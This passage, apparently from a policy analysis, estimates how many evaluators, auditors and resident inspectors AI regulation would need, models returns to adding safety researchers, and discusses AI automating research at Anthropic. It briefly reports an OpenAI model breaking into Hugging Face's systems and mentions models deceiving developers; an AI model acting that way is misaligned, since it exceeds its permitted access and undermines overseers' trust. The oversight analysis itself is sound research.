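The low case has four developers, as in the June draft, and two evaluations a year for each. The high case has nine developers, the number of companies that received the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and six evaluations a year for each. The Massachusetts schedule would require six a year of a developer with two major models.

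The time an evaluation takes is much harder to establish, because evaluators rarely publish how long their staff spend on one. Published work gives some idea of team size. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on the abilities of public models, lists 11 contributors. The high figure is 33 person-months, or 11 people for three months, and the low figure is six person-months, or six people for one month. Both durations are guesses. Some of the 11 may have spent only a few days on the update, which covers several models.

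Both cases also include other tasks:

- **Resident evaluators.** The low case has two per developer, the minimum number of resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant. The high case has six, like the METR group.
- **Audits.** The low case has one a year, as in Illinois, with four people working for three months. The high case has two a year, as in the June draft, with ten people working for six months. The team sizes are assumptions.
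- **Incident response.** The low case has 12 serious incidents a year that take two person-months each, and the high case has 60 that take four. These are also assumptions. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked both METR and Redwood Research to investigate, so one incident can occupy two teams.
- **Standards.** The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, planned for 14 staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. The low case has one such body, which would also approve auditors, and the high case has three.

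Managers, lawyers and other support staff add 25% in the low case and 100% in the high case.

| Task | Low case | People | High case | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 4 × 2 × 6 / 12 | 4 | 9 × 6 × 33 / 12 | 149 |
| Resident evaluators | 4 × 2 | 8 | 9 × 6 | 54 |
| Audits | 4 × 1 × 12 / 12 | 4 | 9 × 2 × 60 / 12 | 90 |
| Incident response | 12 × 2 / 12 | 2 | 60 × 4 / 12 | 20 |
| Standards and approval of auditors | 14 | 14 | 3 × 14 | 42 |
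| Support staff | 25% | 8 | 100% | 355 |
| Total | | 40 | | 710 |

The estimate is therefore 40 to 710 people, and the upper half of that range agrees with the estimate of hundreds based on other industries. The range excludes developers' own staff, although the EU, California and New York place most duties on developers. Companies already employ some of the people they need to meet those duties. Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines implies about 100 safety staff per developer, or 900 across nine developers, which is more than the 710 outsiders in the high case.

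To see which input matters most, the next table starts from the high case and changes one input at a time to its low value.

| Input changed to its low value | New total |
|---|---|
| Developers, from 9 to 4 | 380 |
| Support staff, from 100% to 25% | 440 |
| Person-months per evaluation, from 33 to 6 | 470 |
| Evaluations per developer each year, from 6 to 2 | 510 |
| Person-months per audit, from 60 to 12 | 570 |
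| Resident evaluators per developer, from 6 to 2 | 640 |

The number of developers affects the staffing estimate most, but legislators can set that number by choosing which companies a law covers. Among the inputs that nobody can look up, the time per evaluation most affects the amount of technical work. If evaluators published the hours they spent on each model, forecasters could narrow the range considerably.

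Fortune reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the low case would cost $19 million a year and the high case about $330 million. The high case is nearly a fifth of the $1.8 billion that major funders of AI safety were expected to give in 2026, so donors could hardly pay for it without cutting other work. AI companies could easily pay either amount, but that might make the evaluators less independent.

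### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of 54 nuclear power plants. That is at least 108 inspectors, about 4% of a staff of roughly 2,800. Most of the other staff work on licensing, engineering reviews, research, nuclear materials and administration.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 52 staff for each nuclear plant. As a rough comparison, a regulator with the same number of staff per AI developer would need about 210 people for four developers and 470 for nine, well within the range of the task-based estimate. The NRC's ratio is too high for this purpose because its staff also regulate hospitals and other users of nuclear materials. But they work with slowly changing technology and safety limits that engineers have tested for decades, so an AI regulator might need more staff per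 company.

Bank regulators sometimes use far more residents. According to press reports in 2012, about 110 examiners from two US agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, one of the country's largest banks. If nine AI developers each had 110 residents instead of six, the high case would rise from 710 people to about 2,600. The number of staff required could therefore depend more on how closely a government wants to watch each company than on any input in the sensitivity table.

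Even 110 examiners did not prevent traders at the bank's London office from losing about $6 billion that year. Resident examiners can watch only part of a large company and depend partly on what its employees tell them. Six evaluators inside a developer with thousands of staff would have the same problem, although they might learn more from automatic records of the models' actions than bank examiners could from interviews.

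Financial auditing is a closer model for the bills that rely on independent organizations. Private firms audit companies that sell shares to the public, and a nonprofit with roughly 900 staff in 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. A similar arrangement for AI would need both auditors and people to judge them. The high case includes only 42 people for standards and for approving auditors, which would be too few if dozens of audit firms entered the market.

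Industries also differ in how much auditing they leave to private firms. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. In telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge evidence on the security of radio devices, and public bodies assess only the auditors. Public bodies are generally more involved when products are more dangerous, which favors the SAFE AI Act's approach if the worst fears about AI are justified.

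### Can a regulator hire in time?

The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would give the government time to recruit. To evaluate the six companies in the White House accord as thoroughly as in the high case, CAISI would need 99 evaluators and 36 residents, 135 people in all. To reach that size from 33 people in 18 months, it would have to grow by about 156% a year.

The whole technical field would reach 10,000 people in three years at almost exactly this growth rate, and training newcomers would likewise take up most of the experienced staff's time. CAISI would do better to hire people who already know the work, but most of them are at METR, the UK institute and the companies CAISI would regulate.

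Chris Painter, METR's president, is more optimistic. He told Business Insider that the field could expand very quickly if industry standards or government rules became clear, and that more AI company employees might then join METR. METR pays similar salaries to the companies but can't offer shares. Painter's prediction is plausible because some technical staff might accept less money for a job with legal authority, but the people he hopes to attract haven't yet left their much better-paid jobs.

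If a law requires approval before release, a shortage of evaluators would also delay new models. If METR assigned all 35 of its people to evaluations, they could complete 70 a year at six person-months each, many more than the eight in the low case. At 33 person-months each, they could complete about 13 a year, less than a quarter of the 54 in the high case. In the high case, the regulator would have to delay most releases or accept less thorough tests.

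Irwin notes that critics say the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines too slowly because of bureaucracy and a lack of funds. An understaffed AI regulator could cause similar delays, which would depend on the length of its queue rather than on which models were most dangerous. People who want AI development to slow down might still welcome them.

### Will every government need its own evaluators?

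The high case counts each evaluation once. If the EU, the UK and the US each evaluated every model separately, the number of evaluators would triple from 149 to about 450, and with support staff the total would rise from 710 to about 1,300.

Governments already share some of this work. METR lists partnerships with five developers and the UK institute, gives technical help to the EU AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST. Adding up the staff each jurisdiction needs would count some people several times. California's SB 53 also inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, so a developer may be able to use much of the same evidence in all three states.

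Sharing has limits, however. A government may not let foreign evaluators test whether a model helps with cyberattacks against its own systems, and a developer may refuse to give several organizations access to its most valuable secrets. The three federal bills would also allow stricter state laws, so states could add audits that cover different questions. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Sharing would help most if governments agreed on common tests and accepted each other's results, while each kept a few experts to check them.

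### Auditors who can only check boxes

People who don't understand the technology could fill a legal quota for audits. If METR's 35 staff had to complete all 54 evaluations in the high case, each evaluation would get about eight person-months instead of 33. Less experienced firms could take on some of the work, but a developer with a deadline would have little reason to choose the most demanding firm.

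The skills auditors need depend on the question they have to answer. An accountant or lawyer could find out whether a company held the safety meetings it promised, and much of the Illinois audit may consist of such checks. Judging whether a company's precautions are good enough, as the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers, takes different skills.

METR's May review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of this kind of judgment (METR, 2026). METR found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. A survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. An auditor with a checklist might have recorded only that the survey was done.

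Skilled evaluators also need access to the models they test. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, although some people thought it had. When its staff tested GPT-4 before release, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities, and they didn't receive the final version. More evaluators with the same access would still have missed whatever changed in that version.

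Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator might still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh one. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators to companies, though it would need more staff to do so.

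The field is small enough for conflicts of interest to arise even without payments. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors, five of whom have since changed jobs. One went to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, one to Anthropic and two to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. People who move between these organizations bring useful knowledge, but a regulator that barred recent company employees from inspecting their former employers would have even fewer candidates.

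### What automated tests leave for people

Software already runs many evaluations, and AI systems can help write the code and read the results. If these tools cut the time per evaluation from 33 person-months to 11, the high case would fall from 710 people to about 510. Residents, auditors, incident investigators and support staff would still make up most of the total.

Designing the tests is harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 study, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated tests may therefore save evaluators a lot of routine work while still leaving a need for people who can decide what to test and what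 a result means.

Some evaluations also require more labor as models improve. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. Its original chart showed that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. If three people each try a task to establish how long it takes, a ten-hour task uses 30 hours of their time, while a 160-hour task uses 480 hours, or about three person-months. If the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the hours needed to time the longest of them would grow eightfold in a year, or a little more than threefold at the older rate. METR's update used tasks whose length it had estimated, which saves time but makes the results less certain. Automation has to outpace this growth before it reduces the number of evaluators.

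### Would evaluators come from alignment research?

The high case requires about 200 evaluators and residents. If all of them came from the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count, they would make up a third of that field. The headcount would stay the same, because evaluation is a kind of safety research, but fewer people would be looking for ways to align models. A forecast that counts only the total number of safety researchers would not show this loss.

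The loss would probably be smaller in practice. Some evaluators already work at METR and the government institutes, and others could come from capabilities teams, machine learning consultancies or cybersecurity firms. Lawyers and accountants could do many of the compliance audits. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions or the related ones about how companies govern themselves.

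Some evaluation work also helps alignment researchers. Evaluators who investigate how a model deceived its developers may learn something that helps prevent such deception, but they probably learn very little from an annual check of a company's paperwork. A legislature that wants to protect alignment research could therefore leave the paperwork to ordinary auditors and keep scarce technical staff for evaluations and incident investigations.

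## How much research output rises when more people are added

Twice as many evaluators can test roughly twice as many models, so counting tasks gives a usable staffing estimate for evaluation. Research output is less predictable, because a new team may repeat another team's work or find that only the harder problems are left. A target in researcher-years leaves out both effects, since 1,000 people working for ten years would meet it just as well as 10,000 people working for one. Growth economists have a standard model that doesn't assume the two are equivalent.

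### The research production function

In the model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, the pace of progress depends on how many researchers there are and how much they already know:

new knowledge per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

S is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing knowledge. The constant θ reflects how productive research is overall. The duplication exponent, λ, determines how strongly output responds to headcount, and φ determines how existing knowledge affects further discovery.

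If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as much. If it is below 1, they partly repeat each other's work.

| λ | Pace with ten times the people | People needed to double the pace | Output added by one more researcher, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2 times as many | 100% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times as many | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times as many | 50% |

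Duplication can happen even if everyone is competent. If teams each pick one of 100 equally promising problems without knowing what the others have picked, 10 teams will cover 9.6 different problems on average and 20 teams will cover 18.2, so doubling the field nearly doubles the output (λ is about 0.93). But 100 teams will cover 63 problems and 200 teams only 87, so λ falls to about 0.45 as the field fills up. Real teams avoid some overlap by reading each other's papers, though they also crowd into fashionable topics. Overlap isn't always wasteful, since one team may succeed where another fails.

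The other exponent, φ, measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discoveries. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers increases knowledge by the same percentage every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps, but percentage growth slows unless the field keeps hiring. If φ is negative, a constant number of researchers adds less new knowledge each year, because earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Economists describe any φ below 1 as ideas getting harder to find. Many of them write the model with β, which equals 1 − φ, so a high β means that ideas get harder to find quickly.

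A field can reduce duplication through better coordination or by spreading the same work over more years, but neither makes the remaining ideas easier to find.

### Why each doubling might add the same amount

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns in a research field are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit. He considers a field of many separate problems, ranging from very easy to thousands of times harder. He assumes that their difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many problems take 10 to 100 researcher-years as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable.

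If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty costs about ten times as much as the previous one, but it contains the same number of problems and so gives the same benefit. To put this in symbols, let d be the difficulty of the easiest problem, b the average benefit of solving a problem, and n/x the density of problems at difficulty x. Solving everything up to difficulty D takes total effort

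E = n × (D − d)

because the problems near difficulty x number n/x per unit of difficulty and take x units of work each. The total benefit is

B = n × b × ln(D/d)

Substituting for D gives

B = n × b × ln(1 + E/(n × d))

Once E is much larger than n × d, doubling the effort adds n × b × ln 2 to the benefit, however much work the field has already done. When E is small, the benefit is proportional to effort, which fits Cotton-Barratt's warning that the rule can fail near the beginning of a field. The rule can also fail near the end, when few problems remain.

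Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt checked other ways of choosing problems. If researchers know the difficulty and benefit of every problem, returns are still roughly logarithmic over a wide middle range. If they know neither and work equally on all the problems, returns diminish a little more slowly. In one of his examples, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the value of extra work falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

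The argument doesn't cover fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest, which is how Yudkowsky and Wentworth see alignment. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the field as a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the difficulty is equally likely to fall in each doubling across a wide range, then each doubling of effort within that range adds the same chance of success. Expected benefit still rises logarithmically with effort, although the field either solves the problem or gains nothing.

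In his theory, nobody duplicates anyone else's work, so it describes only ideas getting harder to find. It is equivalent to the growth model with λ = 1 and φ below 1, as long as each 1% increase in knowledge is equally valuable. With those values, A^β eventually grows in proportion to total effort, so each doubling of effort raises A by the same percentage. Duplication would make the returns to a sudden expansion lower than his curve implies.

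The companion essay *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites evidence for logarithmic returns from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as total production grows) and the history of research. This is moderate evidence at best, because many curves that flatten look logarithmic over a limited range.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They collected data on computer chips, agriculture, health, individual firms and the US economy. For each, they calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. For the US economy, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers.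 In most of their data, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

Their clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

Extra research effort still went with large gains in chips. Chip density doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. Density therefore grew roughly five times as fast as research effort. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year and research effort by 5.2%, a ratio of 0.27. The same percentage increase in effort thus went with a gain more than 15 times as large in chips as in the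 economy overall. Someone who expects safety research to resemble "science in general" could therefore defend a very wide range of forecasts.

These figures can't separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas becoming harder to find. If λ is 1, ideas in chip research became 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, the 18-fold increase in staff raised effective research effort only 4.2-fold (the square root of 18), so ideas became 4.2 times harder to find and duplication accounts for the rest. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors assumed a λ of 1 and estimated a β of 3.1, which means a φ of −2.1.

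Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews the debate that followed and finds considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort doesn't produce constant growth. People disagree more about why. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, use agricultural data to question whether researchers have become less productive. They treat knowledge as something that loses value over time and pays off over a long period, so comparing a year's research with the same year's growth can mislead.

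The point about earlier research losing value probably applies strongly to AI safety. A test that reveals deception in one generation of models may fail on the next, and some researchers then have to develop a replacement before the field can advance. The field therefore needs a certain number of people just to maintain its current capabilities. A small field could look unproductive because maintenance takes up most of its time, even if additional people would be very productive.

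### Published estimates of λ

Measuring λ separately is difficult because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge usually grow together. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.974 between the two series in the US productivity data, so 67 years of observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. The paper's best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. This is too imprecise to rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect.

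They got a much more precise result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress by playing strength and its research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and φ at about 0.52. This λ measures the effect of running more tests rather than adding more developers, so it doesn't directly apply to forecasts about staff.

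The estimates for four other areas of software measure research input by the number of people writing papers. The central estimates of λ were between 1.3 and 2.1, which would mean increasing returns, but each rests on a single figure for long-run progress. These results mostly reflect the limits of the data. For computer vision, for example, the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so ten times as many authors would double the pace of progress at the low end and multiply it by a million at the high end.

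Earlier studies generally found lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from about 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research input. Those based on patents fall between 0.12 and 0.34. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labor, which is closer to headcount. None of this literature covers a young field whose members expect it to grow tenfold.

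Economists disagree even more about φ. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and concluded that φ is high but below 1, meaning that existing knowledge greatly helps researchers produce more. US productivity data, by contrast, imply a φ of −2.1. Part of the gap probably comes from what economists count as knowledge, since researchers can keep producing patents at a steady rate while each patent raises productivity less.

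Recent models of AI progress rely on this uncertain evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, a figure that Bloom and his co-authors assumed. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a λ of 0.4 for software research to calculate how fast ideas get harder to find, but then uses 0.14 to calculate another constant. Ten times the investment would multiply the pace of progress by 2.5 with a λ of 0.4, but by only 1.4 with a λ of 0.14.

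| Source | What the exponent applies to | λ | Pace with ten times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | various measures of research input in earlier studies | 0.10–0.85 | 1.3–7.1 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | tests of the chess program Stockfish | 0.39 | 2.5 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | researchers in the US economy | 1.33, too uncertain to use | 21 times |
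| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | researchers, by assumption | 0.75 | 5.6 times |
| *GATE* | spending on software research | 0.4 or 0.14 | 2.5 or 1.4 times |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate for AI research. It puts the return to research effort, which is λ divided by β, at about 1. This is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (the reduction in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth of research effort, both of which had roughly tripled each year. The estimate doesn't determine λ, because the ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. Effort here also includes computing power, so the figure doesn't show what more staff alone would achieve.

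Even the ratio is uncertain. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise the return to about 2.1. Dividing the two growth rates can also mislead. In the Stockfish study, this shortcut gives a return of 2.4, while a fuller statistical model gives 0.82.

The evidence suggests that a λ of 1 is optimistic for a large expansion, but it doesn't justify a precise lower value. Values of 0.5 and 0.75 are reasonable for testing how much a target depends on duplicated work, though neither was measured from safety research.

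### Where safety research sits on the curve

Adding people to a small field can bring rising returns if some investments are worthwhile only when enough people share them. Suppose 20 people could build and maintain software that makes everyone else 10% more productive. In a field of 150, this would reduce output, because the other 130 would produce only as much as 143 people do now. The investment breaks even at 220 people, and in a field of 600 it raises output by 6%. Specialization works similarly, since a group of 50, unlike a group of five, can employ someone who only maintains its experimental software.

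AI Impacts, a project that researches questions about the future of AI, describes a pattern in which organizations become more efficient as they grow, up to some threshold, and less efficient beyond it. It also notes that studies of countries and universities have found different returns to scale. The technical safety organizations in McAleese's 2025 count averaged only nine full-time-equivalent staff, so many of them could plausibly gain from growing, whether or not the field as a whole has reached its best size.

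These gains are limited, however. In the software example, doubling the number of people from 600 to 1,200 multiplies output by 2.03, and modest duplication of work would cancel the small gain beyond doubling.

Untested research agendas make a stronger case for high returns. If n agendas are equally promising and S people divide themselves evenly among them, total output is proportional to

n × (S/n)^λ = n^(1 − λ) × S^λ

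With an exponent of λ = 0.5 within each agenda, ten times as many people on the same agendas would produce 3.2 times as much research. If they also worked on ten times as many agendas, they would produce ten times as much, because no agenda would become more crowded. If the number of agendas only doubled each time the field quadrupled, the exponent for the whole field would be 0.75. Woods and Habryka's disagreement over whether newcomers start new agendas is therefore largely about n, the number of agendas.

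Silva's count of safety papers suggests that some topics are crowded and others nearly empty. Even allowing for work that doesn't appear in conference papers, a newcomer to the topics most directly related to catastrophe would probably duplicate less research than a newcomer to a crowded topic.

The opposite view is that the field has already found the easy results. Researchers begin with problems they can solve, and one estimate puts the work done so far at about 10,000 researcher-years. On Cotton-Barratt's curve, each doubling of the total yields the same amount of progress, so the next doubling would take another 10,000 researcher-years and the one after that would take 20,000. The remaining problems may also be harder in a way that more people can't overcome, as Wentworth believes.

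Easy problems don't necessarily run out, though. Cotton-Barratt observes that the number of questions in a field often increases as people work on it. Each new generation of AI models also makes new experiments possible, some of them quite simple. This favors a λ close to 1 for the next doubling or two of experimental work, at least if newcomers spread out across problems. The same value is much harder to justify for theory, or for growth from 600 people to 10,000.

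### What each curve implies for a target

Duplication matters most when a field has to finish by a deadline. If it has to produce a fixed amount of knowledge, φ affects how much work that takes, but λ determines how many extra people it takes to finish sooner. Let T₀ be the time a field of the present size, S₀, would need. To finish in a time T instead, the field needs

S = S₀ × (T₀/T)^(1/λ)

The table applies this to a guess that 40,000 to 90,000 researcher-years of alignment work remain. It assumes that the field now has 1,800 people, counted under the same broad definition as the guess, and it ignores training time.

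| Remaining work at the field's present size | Deadline | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 researcher-years | 10 years | 4,000 people | 5,200 | 8,900 |
| 90,000 researcher-years | 10 years | 9,000 people | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 40,000 researcher-years | 3 years | 13,000 people | 26,000 | 99,000 |
| 90,000 researcher-years | 3 years | 30,000 people | 77,000 | 500,000 |

With a λ of 0.5, a target of 4,000 to 9,000 people rises to 8,900 to 45,000. In the first row, the larger field would also need 89,000 researcher-years for work that a field of the present size could do in 40,000. If returns were rising, with a λ of 1.2, about 3,500 people would be enough. Duplication strengthens the case for starting early or gaining more time, because a crash program works faster but repeats more work.

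Logarithmic returns give a different estimate of what a field ten times larger would achieve. If a field has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work, 1,800 people would add 1,800 in the next year, while 18,000 people would add 18,000. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, the larger group would make 6.2 times as much progress that year. Over ten years, if both groups stayed the same size, its advantage would shrink to 2.9 times, because it would reach the difficult problems sooner.

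*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a more pessimistic alternative, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the current number of researchers. Growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 would then speed up progress by only a third. But that result depends on the unit. If the formula counted teams of ten instead of individuals, the same expansion would speed up progress by half. This makes the formula a poor basis for a headcount target unless someone can justify the unit.

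The shape of the curve also determines when a field should stop growing. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 people, one more researcher does three times as much good as the same person could do elsewhere. If returns to the size of the field are logarithmic, that advantage disappears at 3,000 people. With a λ of 0.5 it disappears at 9,000, and with a λ of 0.75 at 81,000. A shortage of supervisors would stop the field's growth long before it reached 81,000, but even a moderate disagreement about λ is enough to explain why one person recommends 3,000 researchers and another recommends tens of thousands.

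If returns rise as a field grows, stopping partway could be the worst choice, because a funder would pay for many people without reaching the size at which they become most productive. Disappointing results from a small field would then be no reason to stop. But a field working on a hopeless problem would also have disappointing results, so a funder would have difficulty telling the two apart.

The value of λ matters much less for a decision about the next doubling than for one about much larger growth. Growing from 600 people to 1,200 would raise the pace of research by 41% if λ is 0.5 and by 68% if it is 0.75. Growing from 600 to 10,000, nearly 17 times the staff, would multiply the pace by 4.1 if λ is 0.5 and by 8.2 if it is 0.75.

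### Data that would measure λ for safety research

Nobody appears to have estimated λ for safety research, and comparing growth in papers with growth in researchers gives a nonsensical value. Silva's count of safety papers rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers would have grown 2.6-fold at McAleese's growth rate. If papers were proportional to S^λ, λ would be 3.8. But the two figures cover different groups of people, and conferences became more willing to accept safety papers. A useful estimate would have to compare output and headcount for the same researchers, preferably with staff numbers for each topic.

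Researchers would also need a better measure of output than papers. In capabilities research, they can track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. A safety equivalent might be the number of expert hours needed to find a flaw deliberately planted in a model. For work without such a test, senior researchers would need to rate the results without knowing how large the team was.

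Good measures alone wouldn't be enough to estimate λ if the field kept growing smoothly, because its staff and its knowledge would rise together, as they did in the US data. Some teams or topics would also need to grow for reasons unrelated to their promise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and computing power teams get, or use AI labor instead of human labor to make the experiment cheaper. Safety funders could do something similar by randomly choosing which of several equally rated proposals get money for a larger team.

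Their easiest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing power, or both. The first answer gives the exponent λ, which is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which progress rises. An answer of 1.5 times the progress gives a λ of 0.58, and 1.7 times gives 0.77. Managers who want more staff may exaggerate, so the survey would be more convincing if someone later compared the answers with what happened in teams that did double.

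A survey or experiment inside one organization would still miss duplication between organizations. Safety groups could measure that by privately registering each project when it starts and having an outsider count how many overlap. If the overlap rose as quickly as in the example of teams choosing blindly among 100 problems, λ would be falling, and the field would gain more from coordination than from its next round of hiring.

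## How much of the work still needs people when AI does research

The headcount targets so far assume that people do the research. If AI systems do part of it, the field could do the same number of researcher-years of work with fewer people, or it might need more people to direct and check a much larger amount of work. By late 2026, forecasters had some evidence of how much AI contributes, most of it from one company.

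### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the 26% as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and puts the share in March at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate may contain errors that outsiders can't detect.

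If AI did 26% of safety research without needing supervision, the same staff could get 35% more done, and a target of 10,000 people would fall to 7,400. But the 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's research and development, not safety work in particular. It also leaves out AI's help on projects led by people, which is probably large. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May.

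METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

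METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

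Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether a lack of human researchers' time was slowing the company down.

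METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a small experiment whose results outsiders can interpret more easily. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment doesn't measure AI's total effect, because nobody worked without AI. Success on this task can also be measured with a timer, so it is much easier to judge than most safety research.

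### Why twice the progress implies ten times the labor

Doubling the pace of progress may take far more than twice the research labor. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

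Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes about four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that labor has to increase about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times.

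Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than a team ten times as large. If the duplication exponent λ is 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to get ten times the effective labor, and if λ is 0.75, it would need about 22 times as many. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

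If safety researchers get the same help from AI, each could do work that forecasters had expected to take dozens of people, but capabilities researchers have the same tools. If AI multiplied both sides' effort by ten, the ratio of safety to capabilities work would stay the same. If only capabilities research got that tenfold boost, the 604 technical safety FTEs of 2025 would have to grow to about 6,000 to preserve the ratio. For anyone who sets targets by ratio, the most important question is therefore whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work.

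Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. As AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that power deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress per year ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

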